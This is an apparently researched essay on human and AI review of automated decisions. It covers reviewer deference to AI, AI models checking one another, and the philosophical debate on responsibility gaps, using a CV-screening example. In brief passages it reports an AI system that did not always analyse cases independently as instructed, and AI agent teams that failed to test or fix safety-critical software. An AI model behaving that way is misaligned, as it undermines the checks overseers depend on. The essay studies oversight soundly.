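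When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's cited sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but the difference is large. A screening tool that quoted a line from the applicant's CV in support of "reject" might be harder to resist than one that showed only a red mark.

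If the screening reader gave way to the AI as often as these physicians did, she could judge applications well and still have a mediocre catch rate. Suppose she would recognise 46 of the 50 wrong rejections without seeing the AI's recommendation. If she held firm on 65% of those, she would reverse about 30, which is the 60% catch rate assumed so far.

People sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acting as second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, probably in part because the AI was less accurate on its own (80.8%) than the human first readers (85.0%).

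Some reassuring results don't measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that adopting a wrong AI output harmed pathologists' judgement in only 0.2% of observations, but that is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. A screening reader who upheld every rejection would also look safe by this measure. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in real clinics that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but this doesn't show how often they would have caught a wrong assessment.

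### Which remedies work

Having reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's is the remedy with the most direct support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people decided whether defendants in mock criminal cases were guilty. Those who decided before seeing a wrong AI assessment were more accurate than those who had already seen it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Judging first helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong, and trainees who judged first were less likely to repeat the misleading advice in their plans or their reasons for them.

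When the AI is mostly right, reviewers may gain nothing overall by making their own judgement before seeing its recommendation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a language model's analysis either before or after giving their own. Physicians who saw it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little if they saw them afterwards.

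Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation weakens the influence of good advice as well as bad. It therefore suits the screening reader, whose job is to find the tool's mistakes, better than it suits a doctor whose AI outperforms most doctors. Even the screening reader isn't fully protected from bad advice. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also judged first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

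The reviewer's initial judgement can also bias the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. An employer that wants two independent opinions has to ensure that neither the reviewer nor the AI sees the other's answer before giving their own.

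Physicians took 688 seconds a case when they judged first and 631 when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it significant. If the screening reader spends two minutes on each application, an extra 15% would add about four hours a month to her work over 800 rejections. This assumes that she was already reading the applications properly. If she had only been glancing at each one for anything that contradicted the mark, judging first would take much longer.

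Showing the AI's uncertainty has also worked in a trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

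The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light averaged ratings from three language models of different families, so the physicians in effect got a second opinion on each recommendation. A light based only on ChatGPT's own confidence might have helped less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), simply displaying an AI agent's requirements and assumptions more clearly helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate.

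Hiding the recommendation altogether stops it from anchoring the reviewer's judgement, and in *AI Knows Best?* people who saw no suggestion did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. But reviewers also lose the AI's help on the questions it gets right. In Skitka's first experiment, students without the aid responded correctly to about 72 of the 88 events that the aid got right, and students with it to 83. An employer might therefore hide the recommendation only where the tool is least reliable, but there is little direct evidence that this works. The closest evidence comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Hiding the answers on those questions would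 apparently have lowered accuracy overall.

Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence that they work is poor. The "Verify" prompt and the order to verify both failed in Skitka's experiment, and students taught about automation bias still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice either, although the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. Making people work through a specific objection seems more effective. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong relied on it less. Users also found the most effective versions frustrating, so a reader with 800 cases may soon start entering the same objection for every case.

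Little is known about how long these effects last. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found only 51 that dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 saw 20 cases each and the physicians in Pakistan saw six, while the screening reader sees 9,600 rejections a year. Over time, she may come to trust the tool more or learn where it tends to fail.

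Regular feedback could help her learn. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people on a commercial labelling platform check images for cancerous cells, which appeared in 20% of them. The work also included images with known answers, on which people received immediate feedback. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the work but raised more false alarms. The screening team could do the same by mixing in old applications whose correct outcome it knows, half of which had been wrongly rejected. But feedback images made up a third of the work in the experiment, and at that ratio the reader would have to judge another 400 applications a month. Epping and colleagues did not test whether fewer would be enough.

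## Putting an AI system in a reviewer's place

The screening reader has no time to check another 400 applications a month, so her employer may be tempted to give the checking to a second AI tool, which wouldn't tire or rush the last hundred cases. The strongest evidence that AI can take over some of a reviewer's work comes from a large Swedish trial that used AI scores to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

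### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

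The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the system's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on at the end of a reading. Their search for cancer was therefore independent of the marks, though not of the score. The researchers wanted the score to influence them because people tend to miss things they expect to be rare, and a high score showed the radiologists that cancer was less rare in that group of images.

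Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
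| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in both the interim and final results. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, which it did.

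The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation, because radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. So most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Early detection is valuable when a cancer is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment when the cancer would never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths. The trial gives good evidence that the new arrangement missed no more cancers than the old one, and weaker evidence that it was better for patients.

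### What made the thinner reading safe

The AI system replaced the second radiologist for more than nine in ten women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and made the decision. The radiologists were also willing to overrule the system. They were instructed to recall every woman with a score in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. When the software failed to process an examination, the woman got the standard double reading.

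The system also seems to miss different cancers from the ones radiologists miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 1,254 cancers using AI scores on the same ten-point scale. Of the 305 interval cancers, 122 (40%) had the top score on the earlier mammogram, so the system had flagged many images in which screening found nothing. Of the 949 cancers found at screening, 69 scored below 10, and for 21 of those, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. Under the Swedish rule, a single reader would be expected to miss about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the cancers found at screening. That loss is small compared with the 122 interval cancers that had a top score, even if many of those were too faint for a radiologist to confirm.

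The researchers could check all this because a missed cancer is usually found later. They waited two years and used the regional cancer registry. The screening team has no such record of the people it wrongly rejects.

The trial also came before the change, and random assignment let the researchers see how radiologists behaved with the system as well as how accurate it was. But the result applies only to the version they tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of one such system gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Under the Swedish rule, that update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads, but another update could increase it.

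Other research suggests that software could take over more of the reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which an AI system read mammograms independently and the radiologists did not see its results. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, one radiologist plus the AI did as well as two radiologists, and so did the AI alone. The images the AI flagged still went to a meeting of radiologists.

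To copy the Swedish trial, the screening team would need one person to read all 800 rejections and a second person to reread the 58 or so that a second tool scored as most likely to be wrong. The total would be about 858 readings a month, compared with 1,600 if two people read every rejection. But the team has already cut to one reader, so the Swedish arrangement would add to its work, and the trial does not support going from one reader to none.

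### When one language model checks another

A second AI tool that checks the first tool's rejections may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

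Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared these ratings with the researchers' own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Judging a CV is partly subjective, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the researchers. Even so, the correlation suggests that an employer who wants a second opinion on job applications would not get a very independent one from a second model.

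Because models share errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how weak this evidence is in a panel of AI judges.

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth depends on *φ*, the average correlation between their errors:

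*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The panel's nine models had an error correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while Kohli calculates that independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. People share errors too, but Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people was worth between four and six independent votes. Newer models have overtaken the ones in this study, but they won't necessarily be more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

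In the screening team's case, suppose two tools each wrongly reject a quarter of all suitable applicants. If their errors were unrelated, the second tool would repeat a quarter of the first one's 50 wrong rejections and catch 37 or 38. With a correlation of 0.39, it would repeat about 54% of them (0.25 + 0.39 × 0.75) and catch only 23. The reader catches 30, so replacing her with the second tool would leave another seven suitable people rejected each month. Using both would be much better. If her errors were unrelated to the second tool's, together they would miss about 11 people, compared with the 20 she misses alone.

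Buying the second tool from a different company may not help much. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims and found that, judging by their answers, two models both accepted about 13% of the false ones. They also used each model's internal activity to estimate which claims it took to be true. By one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. Two models can both be wrong because each is often wrong, so the second tool's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

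Giving the same model new instructions is an even cheaper way to get a second opinion, and probably a worse one. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight set-ups of GPT-4o to sort questions to the UK prime minister by topic. On 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label. Yorke also tested a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a person. At the same threshold, the rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. An employer that wanted to sort rejections by risk, as the Swedish trial sorted mammograms, would first have to check that its tool's scores reflected that risk.

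How often models fail together also varies by task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the questions in a mathematics test, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model in a larger group. An employer cannot infer from either figure how often two tools will misjudge the same CV.

Models that grade other models' work have a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. If the screening team used a model to settle disagreements between the tool and the reader, it might accept the tool's wrong answer when the reader was right. High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model can do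 the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Teams of AI agents

Some organisations go further and use a team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, both to do the work and to check it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Anthropic model. Each single agent or team had to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average,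 but no software could meet both requirements.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on another.

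Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of it on the recommender task. Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to find these behaviours in the transcripts, so their explanation depends on an AI system reviewing AI work.

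Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether the programmers reviewed one another, each had its own reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. A group chat helped only some of the models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Making one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the models compared with an ordinary team. Having the manager write down the safety requirements beforehand raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32.

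The study covered only Anthropic's models, and a team that missed more cases also spent less, which was one of its goals. Still, the result resembles the experiments in which people checked less when they shared the job. Adding checkers helps little if each looks only at its own part and none is assigned to test the whole.

### Testing a proposed replacement

Before replacing the reader with a second tool, the screening team's employer should test what share of known errors the tool catches. The employer can plant some of these errors for the test. The tool should catch at least 60% of the errors, as the reader does, without reversing many more of the 750 correct rejections than the reader does.

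Planted errors may be too easy to catch, however. If someone marks an obviously qualified applicant "reject", almost any model will spot the mistake. The first tool's real errors have already misled one model, so the second tool in the example above might catch nine in ten planted errors but only 23 of the 50 real ones. The employer therefore also needs to run the second tool on the first tool's real errors and count how many it repeats.

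The team knows only about the errors that a reader reversed. To find others, someone who has seen neither tool's verdict would have to read a batch of the rejections that everyone let stand. The employer should repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its software.

Somebody also has to answer for the errors that both tools miss, because neither tool can be held to account. In Sweden, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, but in the screening team, the two tools would turn away 27 suitable people a month without anyone opening their applications. Before making the change, the employer should decide who will answer to those applicants and give that person the power to bring the human reader back.

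## The argument that AI leaves a responsibility gap, and the replies

If two AI tools turned away 27 suitable people a month without anyone opening their applications, the employer might say that nobody was to blame, because nobody knew about the errors or could have stopped them. Philosophers have debated this defence for two decades. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone should seemingly be held responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

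Suppose one of the rejected applicants had "inventory lead" as her last job title. The vacancy requires stock control experience, which she has, but the tool does not connect her job title with that skill and marks her "reject".

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. A person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in the light of them. Ordinary machines fit these conditions well. The manual tells the user what the machine will do, and so passes control of it from the maker to her. If she burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour depends on data that they meet after leaving the factory. The argument runs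 as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what would happen.
2. The maker of a learning system cannot predict or control what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The user cannot do so either, because no manual can list the system's behaviour in advance.
4. The system itself cannot bear responsibility.
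5. So for some of the harm that learning systems cause, nobody is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but could not have predicted this delay. The maker also could not have prevented such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

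The argument applies less well to a screening tool that stays fixed after installation than to the lift. The tool's mistakes are still hard to predict, because nobody can read a neural network's rules directly. But the employer can test the tool, and the results will still apply next week because the tool won't have changed.

### Sparrow on weapons and Danaher on punishment

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers could not predict the decision. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine made the choice, but Sparrow doubts that we could meaningfully hold it responsible. He adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use: a just war requires that someone can be responsible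 for the deaths in it. Accidents will sometimes violate this requirement, but it is unethical to use a weapon that typically does.

Sparrow bases this requirement on respect. The relatives of a dead soldier are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. A rejected applicant has much less at stake, but she has the same kind of claim to an answer.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer harm want to find and punish a culpable wrongdoer. As robots cause more of the harm, this desire will more often have no proper target, because a robot cannot deserve punishment. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in legal liability, presumably because an insurer can pay compensation but cannot deserve punishment on someone else's behalf. According to Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*,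 Danaher fears that the public will lose trust in the law if it cannot satisfy this desire. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. The retribution gap probably matters less in hiring than after a fatal crash, since the inventory lead may want an interview more than she wants anyone punished.

### Four gaps in one rejection

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of at least four problems. The causes include secrecy and complicated organisations as well as machine learning, so a gap can arise even when the software does not learn.

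| Gap | What is missing | In the inventory lead's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because everyone involved has a good excuse | The reader had no time, the team leader relied on the supplier's tests, and the supplier could not foresee this application |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | She asks why she was rejected, and the reader can say only that the tool marked her "reject" |
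| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | If the employer is a city council, its officials cannot tell councillors how the tool ranks people, because the supplier keeps the method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to carry it out | The leader assumes that errors are the supplier's concern and never looks through the rejections |

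The last gap arises before anyone is harmed, and it can lead to the others. If the leader had looked through the rejections, he might have noticed that the tool misreads job titles.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects that grouping these problems together is confusing, because solving one may leave the others unsolved. For instance, the supplier could publish its method, and there might still be nobody who deserved blame. This is also a good reason to consider the four problems separately when judging a remedy.

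### Foreseeable risk

Many critics deny that responsibility requires as much control as Matthias and Sparrow demand. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had lost control of the car and could not have known that a seizure was minutes away. But he knew he might have one and chose to drive anyway, so he is responsible. Likewise, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon does not know which civilians it might kill, but does know it might kill some. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm can still control the risk of it.

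Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a maker might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he thinks such a figure doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't rule out errors. This is a stricter test than we use elsewhere. A restaurant that stores chicken badly doesn't know which customer will fall ill, but it is still to blame when one does. The screening team's employer can't know in advance which rejections are wrong, but it could find out that about 50 in 800 are.

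The handbook chapter goes too far in the other direction by concluding that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the result. Drivers know that cars kill people, yet we don't blame a careful driver when a child runs out in front of her. Knowing about a risk makes someone blameworthy only if it was unreasonable to take it, or to take it without more precautions, so the reply needs a standard of reasonable care.

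Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some harm for which nobody is culpable if the risk is as low as technology allows and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have settled that standard for bridges, but nobody has settled it for AI. If engineers decide how low the risk must be, they may honestly conclude that they did everything anyone could expect, while the public reasonably expects more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor was negligent. This is a good reason not to let suppliers set the standard, but some failures to take reasonable care are obvious without a settled standard, such as an employer never checking any rejections.

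The reply is weaker when the people involved did take care. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt imagines a hiring tool whose developers tested it for bias and found none. The employer bought it because a trusted independent body had certified it. The tool still discriminates against a Black woman, because its bias appears only for a rare combination of race and gender. Everyone knew that hiring tools can be biased, but that does not show anyone was careless. The handbook chapter also accepts that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

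### When nobody is at fault

If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is to blame for what happened to the applicant. Simpson and Müller note that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that society accepts this. Matthias agrees about ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. It is not obvious why we should react differently when a rover that learns steers itself into the hole.

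Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that strong intuitions call for and the amount that our theories let us assign. By this definition, a storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because on reflection nobody expects to find a culprit. Himmelreich proposes asking whether a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A recruiter who carelessly turned down the inventory lead would have been responsible, so a tool's rejection of the same applicant seems to call for an explanation that a storm does not.

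Other philosophers doubt that such cases are common or serious. Da Silva reports that Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage", because even harm caused by AI systems comes from the recklessness or malice of the people who develop or use them. Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible and include more than blame. An employer that did nothing blameworthy may still owe the applicant its reasons.

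That would meet her request for an explanation, but Da Silva doubts that explanations are enough when the victim needs redress. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful. The handbook chapter answers that a programmer can often correct a system even when there is nobody to punish. This is true once somebody has noticed the fault. But an employer doesn't meet the people it wrongly rejects, and it has little reason to look for them unless it could be blamed or made to pay.

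Danaher has since argued that some gaps are worth having. One of his examples, reported in The Irish Times' interview with Matthias, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, is deciding which Covid-19 patients get a ventilator. He argues that any choice would leave a moral stain on the doctor, and that an AI system could spare her that. Matthias replies that the system's choice would still rest on somebody's values, only less visibly, and that rolling dice would be better. Whoever is right about ventilators, the inventory lead lost out because the tool misread her application, not because of a tragic choice between equally good candidates.

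Gogoshin goes further than Danaher and questions the value of blame, arguing that blaming people does real harm and that we can prevent wrongdoing and pursue justice in other ways. Gogoshin thinks that AI does not threaten those aims and that the people and agendas behind it matter more than its opacity. It would still have to be someone's job to find and correct the tool's mistakes.

### Taking responsibility without fault

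The team leader could also volunteer to answer for the rejection although he did nothing wrong. Gogoshin describes such a proposal by the philosopher Elinor Mason, who argues that people can become responsible for biased acts they did not fully control if they take responsibility for them. But Mason doesn't think they have a duty to do so. They have a reason to do it only if they value a good relationship with the other person, and an employer may not care about its relationship with a stranger it has turned down.

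Some proposals hold that a chief executive or commander should fill the gap because of their role. Maximilian Kiener has identified a dilemma for these proposals, as Da Silva explains. If that person is blameworthy, there was no gap to fill, and if not, they have no blame to accept. Kiener suggests instead that someone could take responsibility after the event and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. David Enoch, whose work Kiener draws on, doubts that anyone can choose to be blameworthy. As a second-best solution, Christian List proposes that when an AI system cannot bear responsibility itself, someone must accept strict liability for the harm it causes and so pay for it even if they are not at fault.

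These proposals can give the inventory lead much of what she needs. The leader can explain, apologise on the employer's behalf and reconsider her application without having been at fault. The proposals don't make him blameworthy, and treating him as blameworthy would be unfair. If they are voluntary, they are also poor incentives, since the employers least likely to check their rejections are probably also the least likely to volunteer.

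### An old dispute about blame

Oimann and Tollon suggest why the two sides make so little progress, without deciding whether the gap exists. Since P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, philosophers have disagreed about whether being responsible or holding people responsible comes first. On the traditional view, a person is responsible if she has certain capacities, such as control, and only then may others blame her. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that our practice of responding to one another with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude makes people responsible.

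Sparrow and Himmelreich both start from the capacities that responsibility requires. Sparrow finds them missing and concludes that there is a gap, while Himmelreich finds that the commander has enough control. Tigard sees no gap because he starts from our practices of assigning responsibility, which can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from practices and believes there is a gap.

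This partly explains why the two sides misunderstand each other, but the problem remains. If blaming practices determined responsibility without any limit, young children would become morally responsible as soon as enough people blamed them. Philosophers who follow Strawson avoid this by requiring that resentment be fitting. To judge whether the inventory lead's resentment of the reader is fitting, we would want to know how much time the reader had and what was on her screen. Those are also questions about control and knowledge, so the two approaches may well agree about a particular rejection.

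Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies caused similar responsibility gaps before AI, through the problem of many hands, but think that opaque software adds a new difficulty. Matthias now sees AI as one part of a wider crisis, because people have become used to things happening that nobody answers for.

### Explanations and the knowledge condition

Schmidt's remedy is to keep a human reviewer in the decision and show her the tool's reasons. A reviewer who knows only that the tool recommends rejection can't tell whether it is discriminating, so we can't fairly blame her for discrimination if she agrees. If the tool shows that it marked an applicant down for being a Black woman, the reviewer knows what she would be endorsing and is responsible if she still agrees.

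Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explanations are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation may make sense only to specialists, or may come only after the harm, when it can help an investigator but is too late to help the reader. People can also be responsible without an explanation. For example, a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour is culpable for that decision, even if nobody can explain the crash.

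Explanations have to be accurate as well as clear. A tool might explain that the inventory lead has "no stock-control experience", which is clear but false. Such an explanation could make matters worse by giving the reader a reason to stop looking. The dermatologists who worked with a language model, for example, usually accepted its wrong answers when a source it cited seemed to support them. To know enough, the reader needs the original application and time to compare it with the explanation.

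### Acting alone and approving a recommendation

Most of this debate has been about weapons and cars that act on their own. The screening tool would resemble them if it sent out rejections itself. If a reader has to approve each rejection, that person could have stopped a mistaken one, so the argument for a gap needs more support.

Matthias discusses such approval only in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer. He grants that an expert could in principle check each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. But the system is meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have an expert, he writes, nobody would need the machine. That has turned out to be wrong, since radiologists in the Swedish screening trial used AI on every mammogram and still read each one themselves. Sparrow accepts that, in the short to medium term, human approval of every strike would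 avoid the problem he raises. He doesn't expect this arrangement to last, because the military pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour letting them decide when to fire.

However, a person who approves a decision may not be fully responsible for it. The handbook chapter describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire after it reports that it has found a terror suspect. Because of a manufacturing defect, the report is wrong and someone else dies. The soldier is still responsible, but most people would say he is less responsible than if he had shot the victim with a pistol, because he relied on the drone's information. The screening reader is in a similar position if she sees only the tool's summary and it leaves out the inventory lead's experience. She can reverse the rejection with one click, but she has no reason to. A reader who has the full application but only twenty seconds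 to read it is in nearly the same position.

Matthias lists circumstances in which people cannot supervise a machine. The machine may have information that they lack, or process too many variables too quickly for them to follow. He also includes cases where supervision is impossible for "economic reasons", which is a different kind of obstacle. A remote village may have no pathologist, but the screening team has people who can read applications, and its employer has given two of them other work. Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines is also weak here, because an employer that rejects 800 people a month may find a screening tool convenient but could hire without one.

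### Who is at fault when review is thin

The reader may therefore have a good excuse that the employer does not share. She could not examine the application properly because someone else decided how many applications she would get and how much time she would have to read them. That person controlled the risk, which is all the epileptic driver controlled.

The employer might reply that the inventory lead would have been rejected anyway. Three independent readers would have missed about 3 of the 50 wrong rejections, while one reader misses 20. If she is one of the 20 and nothing else sets her apart, there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the two readers who were cut would have caught the mistake. If all three had used the same faulty summaries, they would have missed 15, and the chance falls to about 25%. But if one of the two had worked in a warehouse and would have recognised her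 job title, she almost certainly lost the interview because of the cut.

An employer is not always to blame for a cut that makes errors more likely. This one may have needed the two readers for something more important. Or it may have tested the review first, found that the three readers were missing the same errors, and reasonably decided that two of them were adding little. But the test would also have shown it the 15 errors that nobody was catching, and it would be at fault if it then did nothing about the summaries. If it never tested anything, ignorance is no excuse, because the handbook chapter's condition is that people know what they should know, and reading a sample of the rejections would have revealed the problem.

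In most cases, then, the people who cut back the review are culpable, so there is no responsibility gap. How to divide the blame between an executive, a team leader and a supplier is a separate problem. A true gap is possible if the employer chose the tool carefully, tested it and gave the reader enough time, and an error still got through. Even three independent readers would miss about three suitable people a month. Nobody need be at fault for those three errors, and it seems more natural to treat them as accidents that the employer should put right than to look for someone to blame.

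The other gaps can remain even when the executive who reduced the number of readers deserves blame. If neither that executive nor the reader knows why the tool marked the inventory lead "reject", she still has no explanation.

### Control without authorship

Walton (2026) argues in *The Decision No One Authored* that a person can control a decision even though no one has authored the standard behind it. Suppose a firm buys a tool that predicts which applicants will be "high performers" and ranks them. The recruiter can overrule the ranking, her employer encourages her to do so, and everyone knows she signed off on the result. But no one has authored the standard, in Walton's sense, because nobody at the firm ever decided that the tool's definition of a high performer was the right one for this job.

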